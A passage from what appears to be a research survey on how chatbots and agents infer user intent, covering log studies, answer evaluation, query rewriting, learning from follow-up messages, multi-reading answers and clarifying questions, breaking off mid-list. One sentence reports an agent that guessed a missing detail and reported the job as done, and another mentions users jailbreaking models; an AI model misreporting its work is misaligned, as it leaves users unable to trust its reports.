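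Office workers use chatbots differently again. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 175,274 prompts sent to Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat in one week of February 2026. Asking for information and refining existing content together made up almost 60 percent, and editing text alone made up nearly a quarter. In an earlier sample of 5.3 million prompts, from June to September 2025, the share of information requests fell from 38 to 33 percent, while content refinement rose from less than 22 to 28.5 percent. The researchers see this as a possible shift away from using chat as search, but they caution that these are only shares, so the number of information requests may not have fallen.

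Writing was also the most common work-related use of ChatGPT, according to data Counts and colleagues took from an earlier study. Copilot users sought information more often than people using ChatGPT for work did, and about a third of their requests for information concerned their own company. Public search logs would be little help with a question about a company's travel policy.

Longer requests make it easier to choose between possible meanings. Fifty words about a garden, for example, leave little doubt that "mint" means the plant. But longer requests also contain more requirements, and one that includes the user's own draft may be unique, which makes the problem of rare queries worse. This is an engineering problem, because models can learn from similar requests, as in search. However, similar wording doesn't guarantee similar intent.

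Understanding a request may also require context from outside it. Counts and colleagues gave their classifier up to three other prompts from the same conversation, because a prompt such as "give me 10 more" is ambiguous on its own.

Kilian and Elsweiler (2026), in *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions*, argue that intent classes built from logs have a deeper fault because logs record isolated requests and seldom reveal the task behind them. To recover the tasks, they interviewed eight clerks at Munich Airport's information desks, with more than 120 years of combined experience. The interviews yielded 720 visitor requests. The same question could call for different kinds of answer depending on the task. For example, visitors who asked "Where is ...?" sometimes wanted a location and sometimes wanted directions.

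Kilian and Elsweiler sorted the requests into 20 main classes and 86 subclasses by what the answer would help the visitor do. For example, they classed a request as "required action(s)" where a topic label might have been "dog travel guidelines". An outside assessor who classified 147 of the requests mostly agreed with them (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.84).

The study's evidence is limited to requests that clerks remembered in interviews at one airport in 2016 and 2017. No experiment has yet shown that a chatbot using these classes would understand users better. The criticism of logs is still convincing, but it applies to search engines as much as to chatbots. It also applies to the Copilot classes, which Counts and colleagues derived partly from logs of ChatGPT conversations. Copying search classes into a chatbot would therefore carry over a weakness they already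 had.

### Scoring an answer that nobody has judged

Search researchers can reuse old judgments to test a new ranking method. Assessors label each document once as relevant or irrelevant to a query, and researchers need no further human work to score a later engine that returns the same documents. If assessors label 20 documents for each of 1,000 queries, researchers can use those 20,000 labels to compare 50 engines as easily as two. But if 50 generative systems each write one answer per query, assessors have 50,000 new texts to judge, and 1,000 more whenever a developer updates one of the systems.

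The simplest way around this is to ask only questions with a fixed correct answer. SimpleQA and BrowseComp, two widely used tests of models that search the web, do this with 4,326 and 1,266 questions respectively. Their reference answers are as reusable as relevance labels, but such questions make up only about a fifth of what people asked in Search Arena. Each question also has one intended meaning, so they are of little use for testing how a system handles a request that could mean several things.

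On Search Arena, the people who write the prompts also judge the replies. Miroyan and colleagues stress that only the original user knows the hidden intent behind a prompt. These judges therefore don't have to guess the intent, as OpenAI's labelers did. The site collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the users 68 percent of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Some of the disagreement probably comes from users knowing what they meant, and some from careless votes or differences in taste, but the figure doesn't show how much comes from each.

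Users know what they meant to ask, but that doesn't make them good judges of everything else in a reply. They favored longer replies and replies with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.285 in their statistical model), but the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.273). These are correlations, and users may have liked the replies with irrelevant citations for other reasons. Still, the results suggest that a vote is good evidence that a reply addressed the right question and weaker evidence that its claims were well supported.

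*Future of Information Retrieval Research in the Age of Generative AI* (Allan, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where 44 experts discussed directions for future research. Their list includes measuring the accuracy of generated responses, exploring the limits of language models as relevance judges and building simulated users. Each would reduce the need for human judgments. However, a simulated user has the intent its designers gave it, so it can test whether a system discovers that intent but not whether real users have it.

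Rubrics offer another way to reuse human work. People can't label a reply before it exists, but they can write criteria for a request in advance, and a judge model can then apply them to any number of replies from any system. The test reuses these criteria instead of document labels, but its results depend on the judge model.

### Whether opacity is the main obstacle

Opacity doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since click models and diversification can still work with search engines that use opaque neural networks. *A Survey of Generative Search and Recommendation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how matching-based search moved to networks that represent queries and documents as vectors, well before systems began to write answers. An engineer can't point to the number in such a vector that stands for "operating system" any more easily than to the number in a chatbot's activations.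 Click models and diversification can still work with these engines because they operate on the list of results and don't depend on how the network scored each page.

Even if a chatbot were fully transparent and displayed its probabilities for the mint request as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it would still have to choose between giving one answer and a combined one. Its developers could change the numbers, but to know whether 0.6 was right they would need evidence of what users meant, and most users would still leave without giving any feedback. The airport visitor's task would be no easier to infer from the request, and every new answer would still have to be judged.

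Opacity is therefore an obstacle, but probably not the main one. It mostly makes errors harder to find and repair. With a transparent model, Anthropic's researchers could have seen immediately that it was misidentifying English-speaking users as Russians. In discussing personalization, Ai and colleagues mention a different kind of obstacle. Search and recommendation systems use records that link users to items and to other users, while language models take in text and images. Ai and colleagues regard it as an open question how to combine the two effectively.

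The case for alignment training is stronger than the explanation of why it is needed. Training is direct in that it can change how a model interprets requests without anyone understanding the model's activations. But labelers can still only guess what users meant, because training doesn't supply the missing evidence.

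## What has been carried over from search, and with what result

Researchers have carried four things over from search to systems built on language models: labeled datasets, query rewriting, feedback from user behavior, and diversification. All four needed changes, and the results are mixed.

### Search tasks as training data

Ordinary text rarely explains what a query is or what makes a document relevant to it. *INTERS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this is why large models sometimes rank passages worse than much smaller models trained for the job. It turned 43 search datasets, including the data from Bing's clarification panes, into instructions, as FLAN did with academic tasks. The datasets cover 20 tasks. Eight concern queries, such as classifying a query's intent or rewriting it to make sense outside its conversation. Four concern documents, such as summarizing them.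 The other eight, such as ranking passages, concern how well a document fits a query.

For each dataset, the researchers wrote 12 templates, which are differently worded instructions with gaps for the data. They also described each task in detail. Filling in the templates gave them 200,000 training examples. They left parts of this material out of training to see how far the learning generalized. The table gives scores for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The last column is the share of the improvement that remained without the material named in that row.

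| Tested on | Untuned | Tuned on everything | Tuned without this material | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All query tasks | 10.7 | 44.1 | 15.4 | 14% |
| All document tasks | 20.9 | 51.3 | 21.1 | 1% |
| All query-document tasks | 10.3 | 46.8 | 29.4 | 52% |
| Intent classification only | 20.3 | 53.9 | 38.6 | 54% |
| Fact verification only | 48.8 | 76.3 | 49.1 | 1% |
| Citation prediction only | 2.9 | 16.7 | 16.0 | 95% |

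As Zhu and colleagues point out, the tuned models beat the untuned one even on material they had not trained on, but the size of the benefit depended on whether similar tasks stayed in the training data. A model trained without intent classification, but with the seven other query tasks, kept about half of the improvement. When all eight query tasks were removed, the average improvement shrank to a seventh. Tuning seems to have taught the model a set of related skills rather than a general understanding of what searchers want. If it had taught a general understanding, the remaining document and ranking tasks should have helped more.

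General instruction data did little to improve intent classification. Training the same model on 200,000 FLAN examples, which don't include that task, raised its score only from 23.3 to 24.4 (the untuned score differs slightly in this comparison). Training it on INTERS without the intent classification data raised the score to 38.6. FLAN did better on fact verification, which resembles tasks it contains.

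The fully tuned model was also sensitive to how the task was worded. Its intent classification score ranged from 47 to 58 across the 12 templates, which all describe the same task.

A high score on these tasks doesn't mean that a model answers open requests well. A model gets full marks for labeling the mint query "instrumental", even though the label doesn't help the user remove mint. The experiments covered only search tasks, with models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. In OpenAI's earlier comparison, GPT-3 tuned on academic tasks did clearly worse than GPT-3 tuned on labelers' demonstrations, which is another reason to doubt that the gains carry over to open requests. INTERS is more obviously useful for building parts of a search system, such as a ranker or a query rewriter.

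### Rewriting the request before the model sees it

A search engine that treats each query as new needs someone or something to fill in what the searcher said earlier. Mao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Know Your Contextual Search Intent*, gave this job to GPT-3.5. Their best method works in three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 reads the conversation, reasons in writing about what the searcher wants, and produces five self-contained versions of the latest query, each with an invented answer.
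2. A retriever turns the five queries and five answers into vectors.
3. The system averages the ten vectors and returns the passages closest to the average.

If q₁ to q₅ are the rewritten queries, r₁ to r₅ the invented answers, and f the function that turns text into a vector, the search vector is

s = (1/10) × Σ (f(qᵢ) + f(rᵢ)), summed over the five pairs.

The invented answers can contain mistakes without directly misleading the searcher, who never sees them. They only need to resemble passages that contain the real answer.

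Mao and colleagues tested the method on three sets of conversations, 63 in all, using a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant passages appear among the top three results. The method scored 0.515, 0.455 and 0.492, while queries rewritten by people scored 0.461, 0.422 and 0.502, so the method did better on the first two sets. Its advantage came from the extra material it used, and doesn't mean that GPT-3.5 understood the searchers better than people did. When the system used only the model's most probable rewrite, with no reasoning or invented answers, it scored 0.441, 0.356 and 0.407, below the human rewrites on every set. In a separate check by hand, 85 to 89 percent of the single rewrites conveyed what the searcher wanted, compared with 59 to 75 percent for an older, smaller rewriting model.

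The averaging step depends on retrieval. Suppose three of the five rewrites of the mint query concern the plant and two concern Linux. The average vector lies between the two topics, and the nearest passages may include some of each. A system that writes an answer can't combine the rewrites this way, because instructions for digging up roots and for deleting a disk partition have no usable average. Calling the model several times is also slow, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that searchers used to conventional engines would find the delay intolerable.

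#### Rewriting for a model that answers

In *QueryAligner*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a small model to rewrite requests in the phrasing that a given large model responds to best. To make training examples, they take a real question, retrieve passages likely to contain its answer, and have the large model write five questions based on those passages. The rewriter learns to produce the one closest in meaning to the original. Reinforcement learning then rewards rewrites for staying close to the original, suiting the large model's style, keeping important details and leading to a correct answer.

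The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-4o-mini, which could look up documents in every case. The "rephrase first" method needs no extra training because it only tells the model to restate and expand the question before answering. QueryAligner's full version also uses chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning.

| Questions | Unchanged request | Rephrase first | QueryAligner without chain of thought | Full QueryAligner |
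|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 50.7 | 53.7 | 53.1 | 54.8 |
| HotpotQA (several facts needed) | 77.2 | 81.4 | 80.1 | 82.6 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical) | 93.8 | 95.3 | 93.6 | 95.4 |

The full version of QueryAligner scores highest each time, but it beats an instruction that anyone could add to a prompt by only about one point or less. Without chain of thought, QueryAligner scores lower than that instruction on all three sets, and slightly lower than no rewriting on the biomedical questions. The gains were larger with Llama-2-13B, an older model, whose accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 44.0 to 48.6 percent.

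These questions also have known answers, so training could reward the rewriter for reaching them, whereas a request whose meaning depends on who typed it has no reference answer. Human raters gave the rewritten questions 4.8 out of 5 for preserving information, which suggests that the rewriter leaves little out. But the rewrites were longer than the originals, and an added detail that helps with a trivia question could be wrong for a particular user.

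#### When users choose between the answers

*User Intent Recognition and Satisfaction with Large Language Models* (Bodonhelyi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested rewriting with the people who had written the requests. The analysis covered 116 participants who used GPT-3.5 and 95 who used GPT-4. Each participant continued ten existing conversations with a request of their own. The model assigned the request to one of 24 intents, such as "tutorial requests" or "decision support", and the participant confirmed or corrected the label. The model then answered the request twice, once as written and once after software had added a summary of the conversation and a template for the intent. Participants chose the answer they preferred without knowing which was which.

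Participants accepted the model's label 75.3 percent of the time with GPT-3.5 and 89.6 percent with GPT-4. These figures may be a little high, because participants saw the model's label before giving their own and could have gone along with it. Even when the label was right, they preferred the answer to their original request 56.6 percent of the time with GPT-3.5 and 53.5 percent with GPT-4. The GPT-4 result is not statistically different from an even split.

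So recognizing the intent correctly did not lead to answers that people liked more. One reason may be that the templates added wishes that users didn't have. For example, the template for factual questions asked for a comprehensive response with references. Another reason may be that the labels were too broad to add much. The tutorial template would turn the mint question into "Provide a step-by-step tutorial or instruction on how to effectively get rid of mint", which still doesn't specify the kind of mint the user means.

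The three studies fit the explanation that rewriting helps most when the rewriter has information that the next part of the system lacks. Mao and colleagues' retriever did not receive the conversation, so the rewrite supplied the missing information. The models in the user study already had everything that went into the template. Liu, Zhu and colleagues' mediator, which sits between user and model in long conversations, is also a rewriter, so its value should depend on the information it has.

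### Follow-up messages in place of clicks

Chatbot developers have few clicks to learn from, but they can learn from what users write next. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used 3.1 million messages that people had sent to BlenderBot, Meta's social chatbot. They trained classifiers to predict how a user would react to a reply, then had the chatbot write 20 candidate replies and send the one with the best predicted reaction. The table compares three definitions of a good reaction. Crowd workers judged the comparisons, and the margin is the percentage that the new reply won minus the percentage it lost.

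| Reaction the system aimed for | Margin over original chatbot | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Whether the user continues the conversation is the measure that needs the least interpretation, and it worked worst. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have provoked people into answering. This measure would be an even poorer target for an assistant, since a user whose problem is solved has good reason to leave.

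The content of a follow-up query is more informative about a user's satisfaction than the fact that they sent one. *Using LLMs to Investigate Correlations of Conversational Follow-up Queries with User Satisfaction* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,061 follow-ups to Cue:, a conversational search engine from the Korean company Naver. Restating the query, excluding a condition or swapping one condition for another was associated with low satisfaction, much as rewording a query is in ordinary search. Asking for more detail was not notably associated with low satisfaction. Trained evaluators, rather than the users themselves, rated satisfaction, and the GPT-4 classifier that sorted the follow-ups was right only 71 to 74 percent of the time. The researchers also removed cases where the evaluators couldn't tell what the user wanted or thought the engine had failed completely, so the sample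 lacks some of the worst misunderstandings.

#### How noisy the messages are

Most of the recent work uses WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. *WildReward* (2026) reports that of 10,000 follow-up messages in WildChat, about 82 percent expressed no feedback and 17 percent were negative, which leaves about 1 percent for praise. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user turn in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS, a collection from a site where people compare models. They found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. Much of the gap probably comes from definitions, because they also counted rephrasing a request or asking for missing information as negative feedback. It is partly a matter of judgment whether a message like "Could you label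 the y-axis?" is a complaint or just the next step.

Software has trouble with that judgment too. When Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in whole conversations, it found only 36 percent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 percent of the messages it flagged contained none.

Even obvious feedback can mislead a system that learns from every reaction. In LMSYS, many of the users who praised a reply had been trying to get the model to break its safety rules, and were pleased that it had. *WildReward* describes the reverse, in which a model correctly refuses a request and the user complains. *Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025), which rewrites users' prompts at points where the users seem dissatisfied, lists unrealistic expectations as one possible cause of dissatisfaction.

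One remedy is to discard doubtful cases. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a system that first uses a model to judge whether the user's reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort don't count. Only clear verdicts get a score, from 0 for a wrong result to 100 for one that is exactly right.

#### Training on what users say

Liu, Zhang and Choi also tested whether the content of users' complaints helps improve a model. They took conversations in which users had complained and had GPT-4o-mini write better replies, once with the complaint and once with only the original request. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on these replies. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, using the complaints gave higher scores in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it gave lower scores in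 all four. For example, training Vicuna, one of the two models, on replies written with complaints from WildChat raised its MT-Bench score from 6.09 to 6.86 but lowered its WildBench score from 26.0 to 23.4. Training it on replies written without the complaints raised both scores, to 6.38 and 28.0.

The researchers suggest this may be because WildBench requests are mostly clear, and a model trained to satisfy wishes that users mentioned only later may learn to stray from the request as written.

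Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, had more success with a method that needs no new replies. It compares how probable the model finds each token of its own reply before and after seeing the user's next message. For token i of reply y, with conversation x and next message o, the training signal is

Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)].

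In the researchers' example, a user asks whether water is wet and demands a yes or no. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects that they asked for only one word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.4 to 0.02. The signals are 0.18 and −3.0, so training makes "YES" slightly more likely and the comma much less likely. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities hardly change, so training on it has almost no effect on the model.

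Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. The model's IFEval score rose from 83.9 to 85.0, and its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares replies, rose from 49.3 to 51.9. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were about half as large, and the score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The method therefore tolerates noise, but filtering helps. The researchers warn that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model toward unsafe behavior.

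#### Whose intent a correction reveals

The objection about "YES" concerns an instruction already in the request, so the lesson applies to anyone who writes such a request. But "No, the operating system" is a poor guide to what the next user means by "mint".

Pooling many such corrections doesn't solve the problem, because people who were understood have nothing to correct. Suppose 1,000 people ask about mint and the model always answers about the plant. The 600 who meant the plant are satisfied and don't write back. Half of the other 400 do, 150 to say they meant Linux and 50 to say they meant the food. A model trained only on these corrections would stop answering about the plant, even though most users meant it. To correct for this, the developers would have to survey the 800 users who didn't write back.

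The problem is smaller when a model learns from the same person it serves. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with users simulated by another language model. For a user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, the adapted model beat the original in over 85 percent of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the user's taste reversed, the model adapted again. Real users are less consistent than simulated ones, so a model would probably learn more slowly from them.

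### Several readings in one answer

In the mint example, an answer that covers both the plant and Linux serves 90% of users, compared with 60% for the plant alone. To write such an answer, a system needs a list of possible readings. A language model can produce the list itself, but it may include readings that nothing supports. *Agentic Verification for Ambiguous Query Disambiguation* (2025) compared methods of listing readings together with their answers. A version that did not check the readings against retrieved documents found more of them but had the lowest precision, meaning that a larger share of what it listed was unsupported.

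Covering several readings is also pointless when they lead to the same answer. In *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025), researchers had GPT-3.5 write three interpretations of each question and checked a sample by hand. None of the valid interpretations changed the correct answer on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but about a third did on StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning. A system could therefore work out an answer for each reading first and mention the alternatives only where the answers differ.

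The price is extra text. Let a correct answer be worth 1 to a user, and let every additional reading in the reply cost each user c in time and attention. If each part fully satisfies the people it is meant for, the average value is

- 0.6 for the plant alone,
- 0.9 − c for the plant and Linux,
- 1 − 2c for all three readings.

Covering two readings is best when c is between 0.1 and 0.3. Below 0.1, it is best to include food as well, and above 0.3 the plant alone is best. This is the same approach as IA-Select, with an added penalty for space. A search engine can mostly ignore that penalty because it shows ten results anyway.

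The right value of c is hard to determine. Votes are a poor guide, since the people who judged replies in Search Arena favored longer ones. The layout of an answer should also affect c. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes ordinary answers that cover several interpretations as wordy and unclear about which ones they address. It proposes stating each interpretation beside its answer. Someone with a Linux problem could then skip the gardening advice, much as they would skip a page after reading its title. The format also suits requests whose answers can't be combined into one text, such as database queries that need different tables. A clarifying question would avoid the extra text but delay the answer for everyone.

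To decide which readings to include and which to put first, a model still needs to know how common each one is.

| Method | What transferred | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Search datasets as instructions | Skill at search tasks similar to those in training | Skill at less similar tasks; better answers to open requests remain untested |
| Rewriting the request | Filling in context from the conversation; small gains on questions with known answers | Averaging over readings; answers that users prefer |
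| Learning from follow-up messages | Rewording as a sign of failure; lessons from instructions the model ignored | A fair estimate of what most users meant |
| Covering several readings | Help for users with less common readings; headings that let people skip | Probabilities based on clicks; room for more readings at little cost |

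## When and how a model should ask

A clarifying question lets the user specify what the system would otherwise have to guess. It also takes the user's time, and some questions would lead to the same reply whatever the user answered.

### What a question is worth

Decision theorists call the expected benefit of a question its value of information. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write it as

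V(a | h) = E[max E(U(y) | h, a, o)] − max E(U(y) | h).

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the user's answer, and U(y) is how useful reply y is to this user. Each maximum runs over all the replies the system could give. The last term is the expected usefulness of the best reply now. The term before it is the expected usefulness of the best reply once the user has answered, averaged over the possible answers.

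In the mint example, with right and wrong answers again worth 1 and 0, the best reply that assumes a single meaning is now the one about the plant, which is worth 0.6. If the system first asks which of the three meanings the user intends, it can always answer correctly, so its reply is worth 1.0. The question is therefore worth 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The formula doesn't account for the inconvenience of being asked, so the system should ask if that inconvenience subtracts less than 0.4. The delay assumed earlier subtracts 0.1, so the system should ask here.

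Other questions are worth less. "Do you mean the plant?" leaves some doubt if the user says no, because the probability of Linux Mint is then only 0.75. The reply after the answer is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9 on average, so the question is worth 0.3. "Is it spearmint or peppermint?" is worth nothing if the advice is the same for both.

The last example shows that a question can be informative without being useful. Yun, Schouten and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Sherlock Your Queries*, reward a model for how far each yes-or-no question narrows down a set of candidates. This reward suits a guessing game, in which their trained model needed 6.25 questions on average against a theoretical minimum of 5.22. But it would also favor the spearmint question, which could halve the possibilities without improving the advice.

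The figure of 0.4 assumes that a reply can cover only one reading. If it can cover several, the question has to beat the best combined answer. Let each additional reading cost every user c in time and attention, as before:

| Cost of an extra reading (c) | Best reply without asking | Value of that reply | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | All three readings | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | Two or three readings | 0.80 | 0.20 |
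| 0.20 | Plant and Linux | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | Plant alone | 0.60 | 0.40 |

When covering an extra interpretation takes only one sentence, the benefit of asking a question barely offsets a penalty of 0.1. Asking becomes more attractive as the number of interpretations grows, since each one lengthens an answer that covers them all.

A system can also answer and ask in the same reply, by giving instructions for the plant and adding, "Or did you mean Linux Mint, or the taste?" Gardeners get their answer at once. If all the other users write back and receive an answer worth 0.9, the reply is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, compared with 0.9 for asking first. If only half of them do, it is worth 0.78. Asking first loses more value when people don't respond, falling to 0.45 if half of all users ignore the question.

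That comparison treats a wrong answer as harmless, which it may not be when an agent (a system that takes actions for the user) carries out the request. Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure which disk partition to delete. Deleting the right one is worth 1, and deleting the wrong one is worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, so doing nothing, which is worth 0, is better. A question that settles the matter raises the expected value from 0 to 1, so it is worth 1. If a mistake were worth 0 instead of −20, acting without asking would be worth 0.95, and the same question would be worth only 0.05.

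### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

Su and Cardie's *Knowing but Not Showing* tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset built from Google searches. The dataset labels 575 of these questions as ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 readings each. One example is "Who played Annie?", since different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014. The models had to judge whether each question was ambiguous and, in a separate test, answer it.

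Most models recognized ambiguous questions fairly well, often 60 to 80 percent of the time, although GPT-4 did so only 15 to 27 percent of the time. Yet when answering the same questions, no model asked for clarification in more than about 5 percent of its replies. Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages to the prompt lowered the rate further. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages signal that the question is answerable, though they don't show which Annie the user meant.

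The gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the models were worse at recognizing clear questions than ambiguous ones, so some of their success with ambiguous questions may come from calling too many questions ambiguous. In the answering test, models were also told to answer directly. And someone with a trivia question may well prefer a likely answer to a clarifying question.

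*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) found that web search does not fully make up for details missing from a question. The researchers took 653 questions that people had posted with images on Korean websites and had GPT-5.1 rewrite each one to include what the person had left unsaid. Without search, GPT-5 scored 48.0 percent on the originals and 57.6 percent on the rewritten versions. Web search raised its score on the originals by 7.6 points, less than the 9.6-point gain from rewriting. A clarifying question might help less than rewriting did, because GPT-5.1 sometimes added facts the person may not have known, such as the name of a video game.

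### What newer models do

Su and Cardie's study appeared in May 2026 but tested models that were already dated, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and including older Claude and Qwen models. Newer models ask more often, but they differ widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three newer models office tasks with missing details and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came about halfway through the agent's actions, when it may already have done a lot of work based on a guess.

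The broadest test is *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), which simulates 35 services such as Gmail and Slack. In 100 of the tasks, the agent needs something only the user knows, such as a new time for a family dinner. The agent is told to search the apps first and ask the user for anything that isn't there. Yang and colleagues ran twelve models in five harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), making 18,000 attempts in total.

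In 29.5 percent of these attempts, the agent finished without consulting the user. Only 4.7 percent of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5 percent of those in which the user replied. Gemini 3.5 Flash consulted the user least often, in 47.7 percent of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra most often, in 96.2 percent. Most of the successes without a consultation were lucky guesses. In all 45 such successes on a task that involved choosing a playlist, the agent picked the same title, and it would have failed if the task's author had made the user prefer another one.

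Some tasks also included explicit instructions about when to ask and when to proceed. On average, these were among the three kinds of instruction that models violated most often. But GPT-6 Astra violated them only 1.1 percent of the time, so current methods can produce a model that follows them reliably.

These figures overstate how often agents skip a necessary question in everyday work, because the researchers kept a task only if a strong model, chosen at random from three, had failed it. But they may also understate the problem, because a consultation may not be about the missing detail. Claude Fable 5 asked for the information it needed in 22 of 30 sampled first messages. In some of the others, it had guessed and reported the job as done.

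#### Asking about what matters

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan et al., 2026) tests whether models ask about the facts that would change their decision. Each of its 43 tasks calls for a plan, such as a delivery route or a staff schedule. The user knows facts that are missing from the records, and for each fact, optimization software calculates how much worse the plan could be if the agent didn't know it. Many important facts are paired with one that sounds just as important but doesn't affect the best plan. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changes the best plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline does not.

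The table shows how the first plans turned out. The loss runs from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not work | Loss | Loss when told every fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
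| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

All four models planned much better when they had the facts, so their main weakness was finding them out. The three that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the twins, so they only slightly favored the facts that mattered. On a set of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned just 37 percent of the facts that mattered, and it no longer favored them over the twins.

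Choosing what to ask is hard partly because a fact's importance depends on what else the agent knows. In the task with the two vehicles, a rule limiting each ride to 25 minutes makes no difference by itself, but it changes the best plan once the agent knows the other hidden facts. The test is also stricter than real life because its users answer only questions about a specific object. They wouldn't answer "Any other constraints?", whereas a real dispatcher might reply with the whole list.

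Tests on programming tasks give similar results. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) reports that nearly all models ask fewer questions than ambiguous coding tasks require, and that letting them reason before replying does not make them ask more. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), two GPT-5 models asked between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked more than four, but with a precision of 40 percent and a recall of 49 percent, so many of its questions were irrelevant and it failed to obtain much of the missing information.

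### Training a model to ask

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) tested the simplest remedy, which is to tell a model to ask when a request is unclear. The prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to bring out the missing information. Training therefore has to teach a model both when and how to ask.

#### Examples the model finds ambiguous

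Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, let the model's own uncertainty decide which questions it should learn to ask about. They take questions the model currently handles badly and have it rewrite each one in more detail, using what it knows. They then calculate

information gain = H(original question) − H(detailed version),

where H is the model's average uncertainty (entropy) over the tokens of a text. If the gain exceeds a set threshold, the question counts as ambiguous for this model, whatever the human label says. The model writes a request for clarification, which becomes the reference reply for instruction tuning. An equal number of questions that the model already handles correctly keeps it from asking all the time.

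With Llama 2 7B, this method selected 3,088 training examples. The tuned model scored 75.7 on ambiguous trivia questions, compared with 71.3 after training on all 10,036 examples with human labels. It also did slightly better on clear questions. The untuned model never asked and scored 0 on the ambiguous ones.

OpenAI's labelers skipped very unclear requests, and these demonstrations fill that gap. But if a model has no knowledge of Linux Mint, the mint request would not register as ambiguous, so this training would not teach the model to ask. The measure may reflect a question's length as well as its ambiguity, since a longer question gives the model more context for predicting each token.

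#### Judging a question by what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi simulate the next turns of a conversation before judging a reply, so that a question gets credit for the answer it leads to. In Pranav M R and colleagues' description of the method, each simulated user interprets an ambiguous question differently, and the preferred clarifying question is the one whose answers best help the model identify each interpretation. For the mint request, "The plant, Linux Mint or the flavor?" would lead to a correct answer for all three users, while "How much mint do you have?" might help only the gardener. According to *Let Me Clarify* (2026), the model then learns from these preferences through direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model.

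Li and colleagues use two rewards. The first compares the probability a fixed model assigns to the correct answer with and without the user's response, which favors questions that bring out useful information. The second rewards or penalizes the decision to ask, depending on whether a label marks the request as ambiguous. Developers must therefore have the correct answer for the first reward and the correct label for the second in advance.

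CollabLLM extends the reward to whole simulated conversations, combining task success with efficiency and engagement. It also tests the trained model on writing tasks with real users. Rewarding engagement needs care, since BlenderBot became more controversial when it was optimized only to get a reply.

### Rewarding the recovery of hidden details

Pranav M R and colleagues create underspecified requests by starting from complete ones. They worked with image generation, where detailed descriptions of photographs can serve as complete specifications. Each training episode has five steps:

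1. A language model splits a description into separate details and writes a yes-or-no check for each, such as "Is the car red?"
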